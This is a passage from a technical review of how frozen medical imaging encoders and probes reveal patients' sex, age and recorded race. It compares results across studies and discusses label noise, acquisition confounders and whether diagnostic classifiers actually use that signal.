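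Age, weight and body mass index each had five bands.

### CheXzero and three radiologists

Yang and colleagues compared their probe on CheXzero's frozen features with three radiologists from the University of Washington, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging. The probe and the radiologists were tested on the same balanced set of 480 MIMIC-CXR radiographs, which would mean 240 from each sex, 120 from each of four age bands and 120 from each of four racial categories. The radiologists had to choose a sex, an age band and a race for every image, with no other information. They had no practice on the task and did not know how many patients were in each group.

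The probe scored 0.92 for women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. The radiologists predicted sex fairly well, age much worse, and race barely better than chance.

The test format favoured the probe, which gave every image a graded score, while the radiologists gave a single answer that didn't show how sure they were. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for combining weak features, a reader who ranked patients as well as the probe (0.78) but could answer only "Black" or "not Black" would get an AUROC of about 0.71, so most of the difference remains unexplained. Practice might explain more of it, because the probe learned from labelled examples and radiologists have no reason to learn to recognise race in their daily work.

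Yang and colleagues do not state which radiographs they used to fit the probe. They probably used images other than the 480 they scored it on. CheXzero produces more than 480 numbers per image, so a lightly penalised probe fitted and scored on the same 480 images could have separated the groups perfectly and scored 1.0. Readers can't check whether the same patients appeared in both the fitting and test sets. CheXzero was also trained on MIMIC-CXR, so its training data may have included the test radiographs and their reports.

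The published 95% interval for race, 0.77 to 0.78, is also too narrow for this sample. With 120 Black patients and 360 others, a standard approximation gives roughly 0.73 to 0.83. The probe still did far better than chance and better than the radiologists.

CheXzero can predict these attributes without a probe. Yang and colleagues used it to compare each image with sentences describing patients of different sexes, ages or races, and took the closest match as the prediction. The scores were lower than the probe's but above chance for most groups. So part of the demographic signal lies in directions that CheXzero already associates with words.

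### Encoders on which linear probes did badly

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* tested CheXzero and five other encoders trained to match medical images with text, a method that OpenAI's CLIP network made popular. The study fitted a linear probe and a small neural network to each encoder's embeddings.

| Encoder | Sex, linear | Sex, network | Age, linear | Age, network | Race, linear | Race, network |
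|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Linear probes for race scored near or below chance on BioViL and BioViL-T, while the neural network scored 0.70 and 0.67. This suggests that these two encoders represent race in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

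Other results suggest that the linear probes were poorly fitted. On CheXzero, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.75 for sex, but Yang and colleagues got 0.92 with a logistic regression on the same encoder and the same hospital's radiographs, almost as high as the neural network here. BioViL-T has a similar discrepancy. The linear probe reached only 0.65, but Pérez-García and colleagues' linear classifier got 75.1% of patients' sex right. With similar numbers of women and men, that accuracy normally corresponds to an AUROC of at least 0.75.

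The study also had just 8,950 radiographs to split into training, validation and test sets for the probes, and it tuned only the learning rate for the linear probes. The near-chance race scores are therefore weak evidence that a linear probe cannot predict race from BioViL's embeddings.

The study found signs that the demographic signal is spread thinly across the embedding. The average embeddings of women and men differed in many dimensions but only slightly in each, and the same was true of other pairs of groups.

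Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, tested how well demographics can be predicted after parts of an embedding are removed. They used MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert embeddings from BiomedCLIP (512 numbers each) and Google's CXR Foundation (1,376 each). They trained small neural networks, not linear probes, to predict sex, age, ethnicity and insurance type, keeping each patient's images together in ten-fold cross-validation. Then they ranked the numbers by how strongly a small change in each affected the prediction, removed the top 10%, 20% or 50%, and retrained the networks.

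Removing half of the numbers lowered the AUROC for sex by less than 0.01. Prediction of the other attributes and of disease barely changed. This is expected from the earlier calculation with hundreds of weak features, if the features overlap enough for the remaining half to carry nearly the whole signal.

A network can predict an attribute that leaves no mark of its own on the image if that attribute is correlated with one that does. For example, most Americans qualify for Medicare, the public insurance programme, at 65, so a network that can estimate age from a radiograph can also predict insurance type reasonably well.

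### CT, brain, eye and tissue images

*Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* reports an AUROC of 0.998 for sex, in line with the best chest X-ray encoders, and 0.878 for race. The CT embeddings predicted age less well than chest X-rays did in Kim and colleagues' study, with an R squared of about 0.42 (1 − (3.8/5)²) compared with 0.555. Their root mean square error was still smaller, at 3.8 years compared with the roughly 13 years that correspond to Kim and colleagues' result, because the CT patients were close in age, with a standard deviation of only about 5 years.

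In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen encoders on two collections of brain MRI scans. They predicted sex with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, so their scores are not linear-probe scores. They kept all scans of one person on the same side of each split. The best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of women and men identified correctly, was 90.9% in one collection and 95.5% in the other.

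The second collection has 708 scans but only 69 people, so a few individuals can change the result by several points. The first collection covers 150 people. The skull had already been removed from its images, so the classifier could not have relied on the shape of the face or head.

Retinal photographs give lower scores. *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* reports an AUROC of 0.821 for predicting sex from photographs that were matched to the right patient and 0.768 for the rest.

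Tissue slides give the lowest scores and the widest spread. Chen applied frozen encoders to 1.3 million slides from 274,000 Mount Sinai Health System patients, with an attention network that combines many small pieces of each slide. The average AUROC across sex, age and race was around 0.61, and results for individual tissues ranged from near chance to 0.85. Lymph nodes, cervix, breast, uterus and skin gave the stronger signals. Hospitals record nearly all patients with cervix or uterus samples as female, so the signal in those two organs must come from age or race.

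### Why sex scores highest and race lowest

For all three encoders on CheXpert, sex is predicted most accurately, followed by age and then race. The small neural networks in the CLIP study gave the same order on all six encoders, except that age and race tied on CXR-CLIP. This order is partly due to real differences in how visible the attributes are and partly due to the labels.

Random errors in a label pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a share α of the patients recorded as belonging to a group do not belong to it, a share β of the others do, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the image. Then

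AUROC measured = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (AUROC true − 0.5)

If 10% of the images labelled male and 10% of those labelled female have the wrong label, a perfect probe scores an AUROC of 0.90. If both shares are 5%, it scores 0.95. A measured AUROC of 1.00 for sex therefore shows that the embeddings separate the sexes and that the sex labels contain very few errors.

Race records are less reliable, and Askari and Golnari point out that the CheXpert race labels fold Hispanic patients into the other groups. With such labels, a race probe could not reach 1.00 even with an ideal encoder. Nobody has measured α and β for these files, so we don't know how much of the gap between 0.78 and 1.00 comes from the labels and how much from the images.

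Age labels are more exact, but grouping ages into bands lowers the scores because a small error near a boundary can count as much as a large one.

### Whether self-supervision increases the demographic signal

Comparing RAD-DINO with DINOv2 is the best test of whether encoders trained on radiographs hold more information about patients than encoders trained on photographs, because RAD-DINO started from DINOv2's weights and both produce 768 numbers. Further training on chest X-rays raised the CheXpert scores modestly, from 0.98 to 1.00 for sex, from 0.85 to 0.90 for age and from 0.76 to 0.78 for race. However, RAD-DINO had an advantage because its training data included CheXpert images.

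Linear probes predicted sex, age and race more accurately from DINOv2 embeddings than from BiomedCLIP embeddings, although BiomedCLIP's training data included about 222,000 X-rays. BioViL-T, which was trained on chest X-rays and their reports, gave less accurate predictions than BiomedCLIP for sex and more accurate ones for age. Radiology training is clearly not the main reason these encoders differ in accuracy.

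The demographic signal does not simply follow diagnostic quality either. In Askari and Golnari's tests, linear classifiers on DINOv2 detected disease slightly less well than those on BiomedCLIP, with average AUROCs of 0.714 and 0.733. The mismatch is larger for CXR-CLIP. When the CLIP study used text descriptions to make it detect disease, it performed close to chance (0.54 on average), but its embeddings gave the highest linear score for race of the six models.

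Models can encode demographics without self-supervision. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) notes that researchers had already found age, sex and race in the features of chest X-ray classifiers trained with disease labels. All six of Kim and colleagues' encoders scored at least 0.71 for race, including the two trained with labels.

Training without labels could plausibly make the demographic signal stronger, but none of these studies tested this properly. An encoder that learns to match pieces of the same image benefits from anything that distinguishes one chest from another, including body build, whereas an encoder trained on disease labels benefits only from what helps to predict the disease. A proper test would compare two encoders with the same architecture, images and resolution that differ only in their training task.

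Pérez-García and colleagues found that sex and age could be predicted much better from RAD-DINO, which learned from images alone, than from BioViL-T, which learned to match images to text. RAD-DINO's lead may come partly from more data or a better network, since it trained on about four times as many images and the two encoders have different architectures. The team had also trained a version of RAD-DINO on MIMIC-CXR alone, with about as many images as BioViL-T, but didn't use it in this comparison. If matching images to text does weaken the signal, it doesn't do so consistently, because MedImageInsight and CXR-CLIP also learned from text and linear probes on their embeddings still scored 0.98 and 0.97 for sex.

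### Comparing scores across studies

BiomedCLIP appears in several of these studies, so we can see how much scores vary with the same encoder. Using one probe design, Askari and Golnari got 0.89 for sex on CheXpert and 0.94 on the NIH images, but for age they got 0.78 on CheXpert and 0.72 on the NIH images. The patients' ages may explain the lower NIH score. Yang and colleagues found that people aged 80 or over account for 16% of the CheXpert images but under 1% of the NIH images. The age score is an average over four age bands, so this group gets a quarter of the weight even though the probe has few NIH examples of it to learn from.

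For race, BiomedCLIP scored 0.68 in Askari and Golnari's average over several groups. It must have scored at least 0.71 in Kim and colleagues' comparison of Black and White patients, because that was the lowest score in their panel. Their comparison leaves out the smaller categories. The hospitals and probe settings also differ, so it is unclear which of these differences affected the scores.

Age scores are the least comparable. CheXzero's 0.94 is for recognising patients under 40, probably the easiest band. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* reports 0.76 for the same encoder, averaged over age groups. RAD-DINO has an AUROC of 0.90 with four age bands in one paper and an accuracy of 72.3% with five in another. These two figures can't be converted into each other without the individual predictions.

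## What in the image gives away sex, age and race

Radiologists can point to signs of sex and age on a chest X-ray. Nobody has found a comparable sign of race, yet linear probes rank patients by recorded race far better than chance. Researchers have looked for an explanation in body size, tissue density, disease, and how hospitals take and process images.

### Anatomy that shows sex and age

On a chest x-ray, breast tissue casts a pale shadow over the lower lungs, and men have larger chests on average. Sex can be predicted to some extent even without spatial information. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each radiograph to the number of pixels in each shade of grey. A neural network given only these counts predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.75.

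Age shows in the lungs, heart and bones. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. The researchers used it to compare radiographs of COVID-19 patients over 60 with those of patients aged 40 or under, with the same mix of women and men in each group. In the older group, the system found overinflated lungs, flattened diaphragms and congested blood vessels, which are signs of chronic disease as much as of age.

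Age and sex also carry a little information about race, because the racial groups in these collections differ in both. According to Glocker and colleagues, 60% of the MIMIC-CXR images of Black patients are of women, compared with 43% for White patients, and the average ages are 61 for Black patients and 66 for White patients. Sex alone could separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.58, and age alone would do about as well.

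### Networks trained directly on race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) began the work on this question in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained every layer of their networks to predict race, so their scores measure how much information about race a network can learn to extract from an image. A linear probe on a frozen encoder trained for another purpose usually recovers less.

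The study used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory University in Atlanta, along with images of other parts of the body. The Emory set had 227,872 chest X-rays, and nearly half of its patients were Black. The study excluded Hispanic patients because hospitals record that category in different ways.

| Images | AUROC, Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same collection as in training | 0.98–0.99 |
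| Chest X-rays, a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT, same collection | 0.96 |
| Chest CT, a different collection | 0.87–0.90 |
| X-rays of the neck | 0.91 |
| X-rays of the hand | 0.87 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |

An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), included something close to a linear probe. The team trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and fitted a new last layer to predict race. This model scored 0.86 for Black patients, compared with 0.94 for a DenseNet-121 trained directly on race.

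Gichoya and colleagues also had to account for a much lower result from Jabbour and colleagues, an AUROC of 0.66 (interval 0.54 to 0.79) on 1,296 chest X-rays from another hospital. Jabbour and colleagues pretrained their network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then trained only its final layers on the new images. The 0.66 is therefore more like the score of a probe trained on few patients, and it doesn't seriously conflict with 0.98.

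### Body size, tissue density and disease

Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations by trying to predict race from each suspected clue without the image:

| Clue | AUROC from the clue | AUROC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 14 disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | up to 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 14 disease labels, CheXpert | up to 0.57 | 0.98 |
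| Age, sex, disease and body size together | up to 0.65 | 0.99 |

The researchers also tested the image networks on groups of patients who were alike in one of several possible clues. Among patients with similar body mass index, the networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99, so weight relative to height can't be the main explanation. But body mass index doesn't measure where a person's fat and muscle are, which a radiograph partly shows.

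Breast density also remains a possible cue. Radiologists grade it on a four-step scale, and a network may detect finer differences in the tissue than the four grades capture. In the 2021 version, the AUROC within single grades ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.84 for all mammograms together.

The disease labels predicted race poorly, and the networks did just as well on radiographs labelled "No Finding" (0.949 for Black patients) as on the whole collection (0.940). The 14 labelled findings therefore probably don't explain most of the signal. However, the labels don't record how severe a disease is, and they omit most of a patient's medical history, including illnesses that a diagnostic classifier may use. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* lists disease severity and general health as possible explanations.

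A network the team trained on MIMIC-CXR data with the same distribution of diseases in each group reached an AUROC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. The article lists this number without discussing it. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set could be responsible, but disease may also matter more than the other tests suggest.

The researchers also considered whether the physical effects of discrimination and hardship reveal race. If these effects build up over a lifetime, race should be easier to predict in older patients, but in the 2021 version the AUROC for Black patients was similar between ages 20 and 40 (0.91) and over 80 (0.93). This test would miss effects that begin in childhood and then stay constant.

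Bone density could reveal race, because earlier research had found it to be higher on average in Black patients. To test this, the team capped the brightness of every pixel at 60%, which removes most of the contrast within bone, and retrained the networks. The networks still scored 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. However, the outlines of bones can survive such a cap, and the team had no method for checking how much bone remained in the images.

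*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes visual features that change along with a classifier's prediction of race. The ribs, shoulder blades and vertebrae stood out more as the prediction moved towards "Black", which again suggests that bone is one of the cues.

The two findings are compatible. Removing a clue tests whether a network can still make the prediction without it, and a network with many overlapping clues can do so whichever one is removed. For the same reason, most of these tests make it unlikely that any single clue explains the result, but they don't rule out a combination of many.

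### Filtered, shrunken and cut-up images

Gichoya and colleagues next tested which parts of the image carry the signal for race. An image can be broken down into waves, from broad ones that carry the overall shapes to fine ones that carry edges and texture. The team removed either the fine or the broad waves from MIMIC-CXR images and trained networks to predict race from what was left. Networks trained without the fine waves still predicted race well until the images were badly blurred. Those trained without the broad waves did so even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

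This rules out a signal that exists only at one scale, such as a fine noise pattern from one type of detector, but it doesn't show what the signal is.

The AUROC fell gradually as the images shrank, staying above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels or more. In the 2021 version, it was still 0.63 for Black patients at 4 by 4 pixels. An image that small can show little more than the patient's general build and the overall pattern of brightness, which also depends on how staff took the picture.

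In the 2021 version, the team also divided each radiograph into nine squares and predicted White versus all other patients. Blanking out any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. Using only one square from the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88, while using only the middle square of the bottom row gave 0.60. So the networks did not depend on something like a lettered marker in one corner.

In another test, a network scored 0.94 for Black patients on whole images, 0.85 with the lungs removed and 0.74 with only the lungs. It had been trained on whole images, so the unfamiliar blank areas may explain some of the drop.

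A signal that appears everywhere in the image could come from anatomy or from technical causes such as contrast and exposure, which also affect the whole image and so would pass the test with nine squares.

### How hospitals take the picture

Patients who can stand usually have their X-ray taken on a fixed machine, facing the detector, so the beam enters through the back. Staff bring a portable machine to patients who are too ill to move, and the beam then enters through the front, which makes the heart look larger and changes where the collarbones appear.

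*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* reports that anteroposterior (front-entry) views make up 75.9% of the radiographs of White patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. These differences make it unsafe to assume, as Gichoya and colleagues did, that the hospitals behind MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert imaged patients in the same way regardless of race.

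These differences are small, and the view alone would separate Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.535. The view may still explain some clues that look anatomical. As the classifier's prediction moved towards "Black", the collarbones sat lower relative to the top of the lungs. They also tend to look lower in the standing view, which was more common among Black patients.

William Lotter investigated such technical factors in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite it as evidence that technical parameters such as the view contribute heavily to race recognition. Lotter also reduced a gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for each view. The view alone reveals little about a patient's race, with an AUROC of 0.535,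 but it can still heavily influence a network's scores by pushing many patients' race scores up or down.

Burns and colleagues provide the best evidence that machine settings are not the whole explanation. They used only Emory images taken on one model of X-ray machine, with the same tube voltage and a narrow range of exposure. Networks given the full images predicted race with an AUROC of 0.99, the same as without these restrictions. Posture and hospital ward could still differ between racial groups. Burns and colleagues describe their data splits only as random, so images of the same patient may also be in both the training and test sets.

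The grey-level counts tell a more complicated story. Decision trees separated Black patients from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.77 when Burns and colleagues pooled all their hospitals, and the paper presents this as evidence that race can be predicted without any image structure. But the score depends on the pooling:

| Images | AUROC from grey-level counts, Black versus all others |
|---|---|
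| MIMIC-CXR alone | 0.60 |
| All other hospitals pooled | 0.66 |
| Everything pooled | 0.77 |

MIMIC-CXR has a much smaller share of Black patients than the other collections. A classifier that recognised MIMIC-CXR images from their shades of grey could predict "not Black" and usually be right, so part of the 0.77 probably comes from telling hospitals apart.

Diagnostic models have also used this shortcut. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes pneumonia and COVID-19 models that learned which hospital an image came from. Tests at other hospitals are a good safeguard against this for Gichoya and colleagues' networks. A network trained only on Stanford's images can't have learned to tell Stanford's images from Boston's, and it still scored 0.955 for Black patients in Boston.

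Medical devices in an image also reflect how a hospital treats its patients. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 15,000 chest X-rays to predict race, selected the images it classified as White or Asian with over 95% confidence, and had their system describe the differences between the two groups. The White group had more implanted ports for giving drugs, more breathing tubes in a particular position, and large hiatal hernias. Seven of the ten main differences for the Asian group described normal findings.

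Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction, but their evidence is too weak to support this. Their system can only report differences it can describe in words, so it would miss a subtle change in tissue texture. On their own benchmark, its first answer was right only 47% of the time. The experiment also found features that correlate with the network's predictions, but it did not test whether changing those features would change a prediction.

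### Cropping, masking and contrast

If some of the signal lies outside the lungs or in the image's contrast, preprocessing might remove it. Sutariya and Petersen tested this on a DenseNet-121 that they had trained to detect disease in 34,400 frontal MIMIC-CXR radiographs, one per patient. They then froze the encoder and trained a new last layer to classify patients into four racial groups. They evaluated it on 1,430 other MIMIC-CXR images, chosen to represent the groups and diseases more evenly, and on 51,627 CheXpert images.

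They compared untreated images with images altered in three ways. Masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping trims the image to a rectangle containing the lungs. The third method evens out contrast in small tiles across the image.

| Preprocessing | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
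| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

None of the methods made much difference on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, cropping lowered the race AUROC by 0.03 and barely affected disease detection. Masking lowered the race AUROC further but also worsened disease detection. Evening out the contrast did nothing useful, which suggests that local contrast is not essential to the signal this encoder retains.

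Cropping the images did not reduce how much race information the encoder carried about patients at the hospital where it was trained, but less of that information transferred to Stanford. This may be because cues outside the lungs, such as the shoulders and neck, are more alike across hospitals than cues inside them.

Sutariya and Petersen present cropping as a way to reduce "racial shortcut learning", but they did not test whether the disease classifier was using race as a shortcut.

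Even without preprocessing, Sutariya and Petersen's score of 0.639 is far below the 0.86 that Banerjee and colleagues got from a frozen disease network of the same design. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views, one image per patient, a more balanced test set and a fourth racial group, any of which could have lowered the score.

### What a race label measures

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, formed by how other people see a person and how that person identifies. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, a later study of the same X-ray collections, uses nearly the same definition. An X-ray machine can't record a social category, so a probe can predict the race recorded in a patient's file only from physical or technical features that are more common among patients with the same recorded race.

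"The model encodes race" therefore means that an embedding is statistically related to the race in a hospital's records. If a clerk enters a different race at the next admission, or the hospital revises its categories, the label the probe is scored against can change even though the patient's body has not. Gichoya and colleagues found a similar relationship at several American medical centres, but it may not hold in Brazil or India, where people use other categories.

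Physical signals can also be acquired rather than inborn. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* links larger upper lungs to a lower predicted probability that the patient is Black. It notes no known racial differences in lung volume and says such variation tends to come from social, behavioural and environmental factors. It also warns that unequal screening and diagnosis make recorded rates of chronic lung disease unreliable. Air pollution, smoking and poor access to a doctor can change the lungs, and all can vary with race for social reasons.

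### Hidden risk or unmeasured confounding

Gichoya and colleagues regard the ability to predict race as an "enormous risk". Doctors can't normally tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so they would not notice if a diagnostic model were treating Black patients differently. The 2021 version gives an extreme example in which a model misclassifies every Black patient, and a radiologist looking at the same images could not detect the pattern. Hospitals could detect it by comparing error rates between groups, so the researchers call for routine audits by race, sex and age.

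They also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but they didn't test this. Their networks predicted race, and the evidence of unequal diagnosis came from other studies.

The alternative view is that the networks detect differences in health, treatment and imaging that nobody has measured properly. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) tested how changes in confounding variables affected the prediction of age, race and sex, using 533,378 heart ultrasound videos from two healthcare systems. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. This view remains quite plausible for chest X-rays, because the elimination tests checked crude versions of each confounder, mostly one at a time.

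The signal could still be harmful if it came from confounding. For example, a diagnostic model that relied on signs of a portable machine could make different errors for Black and White patients if portable images were more common in one group.

Better data could show how much of the signal is technical. Burns and colleagues suggest a prospective study that uses one machine, with the same settings and protocol, for every scan and controls for body mass index and disease. If race prediction fell close to chance under those conditions, confounding would be the main explanation. If it stayed near 0.99, the patients' bodies would have to differ in some way that correlates with recorded race. Separating ancestry from living conditions would then require data on both, such as genetic ancestry, income, occupation and exposure to pollution.

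An easier test uses existing archives, where some patients have both a portable and a standing radiograph, taken days apart. Their recorded race is the same for both images, so a consistent change in the network's race score between the two would have to come from the imaging or from a change in the patients' health.

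## Information that is present versus information a classifier uses

A probe can predict race from an embedding even if the diagnostic classifier doesn't use that information, because the two are separate sets of weights applied to the same numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, makes the general point that an embedding can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Banerjee and colleagues predicted race from a frozen disease network with an AUROC of 0.86 and concluded that such networks are likely to pick up racial cues and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The probe result alone does not show that the diagnosis relies on race.

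### Colours and shapes

Glocker and colleagues explain the problem with a toy example. Each item is a blue or orange cross or circle. A network represents each item with two numbers, and the task is to tell the colours apart.

In the simplest case, colour depends only on the first number and shape only on the second. A network trained on colour does not need to keep the second number, so a probe for shape fails.

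Colour and shape can also depend on both numbers in different ways. For example, the sum might give the colour and the difference the shape. The network has to keep both numbers to get the colour right, so a shape probe can score perfectly even though knowing the shape doesn't help predict the colour.

The two properties can also be correlated. If nearly all crosses are blue and nearly all circles are orange, the same weighted sum separates crosses from circles and blue from orange, so a classifier for one property also predicts the other in most cases.

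In medical imaging, disease takes the place of colour and race takes the place of shape. A successful race probe rules out only the arrangement with separate features. It doesn't distinguish shared features from entangled ones, and the disease score varies with race only if the features are entangled. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. It is positive whenever a classifier uses race, and perhaps often when it doesn't. A higher probe score doesn't show that the classifier uses race, because the shape probe was perfect in an example where shape was irrelevant.

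The claim of 100% sensitivity is true for linear classifiers, at least with unlimited data. The disease classifier's weights can themselves serve as a race probe. If disease scores tend to be higher in one racial group, those weights predict race better than chance, and the best linear probe must do at least as well.

### Two directions in one embedding

The same argument works with arrows. A linear diagnostic classifier gives an embedding x the score w·x + b. Let v be the average embedding of Black patients minus the average embedding of White patients. Moving a patient's embedding by v changes the score by

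w·(x + v) − w·x = w·v

If w·v is zero, the average score is the same in both groups, however well a probe separates them.

Suppose an embedding has two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the group means differ by v = (1, −1). The best race probe subtracts the second feature from the first and has an AUROC of 0.84. A disease classifier with weights w = (1, 1) has w·v = 0, so its scores carry no information about race. With weights (1, 0.5), w·v is 0.5, and the disease score alone would separate the groups with an AUROC of 0.62. The embedding and the probe's AUROC are the same for both classifiers.

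With more features of this kind, the standardised distance between the groups' disease scores is the best probe's distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and v. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.036. In the earlier example of 768 weak features, where the race probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, a random w would separate the groups with an AUROC of only 0.51. But training doesn't pick w at random, and it can tilt w towards v if a disease is more common in one group, so the angle has to be measured.

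Real features are correlated, which makes the ordinary angle between two sets of weights misleading. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of probes for truthfulness in language models, compares weights w and u with a cosine that takes account of Σ, the covariance of the embeddings:

cos_Σ(w, u) = wᵀΣu / (√(wᵀΣw) √(uᵀΣu))

The cosine similarity between two probes can be calculated so that directions in which the embeddings hardly vary count for little. This version explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe fitted to one kind of statement worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Researchers could calculate it between a race probe and a disease classifier.

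Even a large w·v doesn't prove that the classifier does anything wrong. In MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) appears in 16% of radiographs of Black patients and 27% of those of White patients, so a good classifier should give radiographs of Black patients lower scores on average. A fair comparison is between patients with the same disease status.

### Encoders with no chance to learn about race

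Glocker and colleagues then tested the probe on networks whose training could not have linked race or sex to disease. They fitted a new last layer to predict race or sex on five frozen versions of the DenseNet-121 architecture. Three had learned to detect disease from labels: one from all patients, one from White patients only and one from male patients only. The fourth had learned to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the fifth had random weights.

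The full results are in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study. The race columns here show the AUROC for Black patients against all others, and the sex columns show the AUROC among White patients.

| Encoder | Race, CheXpert | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Sex, CheXpert | Sex, MIMIC-CXR |
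|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.79 | 0.80 | not tested | not tested |
| Disease, male patients only | not tested | not tested | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Random weights | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Whole network trained on race or sex | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A network trained only on White patients can't have learned an association between race and disease, yet race was about as easy to predict from its embeddings as from those of the network trained on all patients. Race was also almost as easy to predict from the embeddings of the photograph network, which was trained without any X-rays.

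A probe on the untrained network still scored 0.67 for race and 0.86 for sex. When other studies claim that a network learned race, the natural baseline is therefore an untrained network's score rather than 0.5. That baseline depends on the architecture, and a probe on an untrained ResNet-34 scored only 0.58 for race and 0.68 for sex on CheXpert.

According to the supplement, the disease networks started from the photograph network's weights, so they could have inherited most of their racial information. Disease training added almost nothing on CheXpert. It added 0.03 on MIMIC-CXR, and 0.02 when all the training patients were White.

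Breast imaging gives a similar result. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, a network trained to predict race reached an AUROC of 0.95. Race models built on three networks trained to grade breast density reached 0.81, 0.83 and 0.79. These scores did not differ substantially between networks whose training data included racial variation and those whose data did not.

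Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) had already run a cleaner version of this experiment on language in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on past-tense sentence pairs, which made tense useless for the task. A probe still predicted tense from one such network with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same design trained on mixed tenses. Most of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the mixed-tense design started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, where guessing gives 50%. In a separate synthetic task, probes could still recover a property that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

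These experiments undermine the probe as evidence that a network *learned* a racial shortcut, but they don't show that the disease scores are free of racial bias. A network trained on White patients can still give Black patients systematically higher or lower scores if w happens to point partly along v.

### Joint training and principal components

Since a probe can't show whether a classifier uses race to detect disease, Glocker and colleagues tried two other checks. In one, they trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together. They reasoned that if race helps with detecting disease, adding race labels to the training should change how well the network detects it. The AUROC hardly changed, staying at 0.90 for pleural effusion on MIMIC-CXR and falling from 0.87 to 0.86 for "No Finding" on CheXpert.

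The paper addresses the objection that the ordinary disease network may already recognise race, in which case the labels add nothing. If so, a probe on the ordinary network should do about as well as the joint network, but it scored about 0.17 lower for race and 0.07 lower for sex. The ordinary network therefore retains less racial information, though it could still use what it retains.

The AUROC also misses a change in Glocker and colleagues' own results. For pleural effusion on MIMIC-CXR, joint training left the AUROC unchanged at 0.91 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. But at the shared threshold, sensitivity fell from 0.79 to 0.74 for Black patients and rose from 0.84 to 0.86 for White patients. Black patients have effusions less often in this collection, so a network that used race as a clue would lower their scores in this way. The change on CheXpert was smaller. These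 results come from one training run, and Glocker and colleagues don't discuss the change, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that race labels made no difference to the diagnosis.

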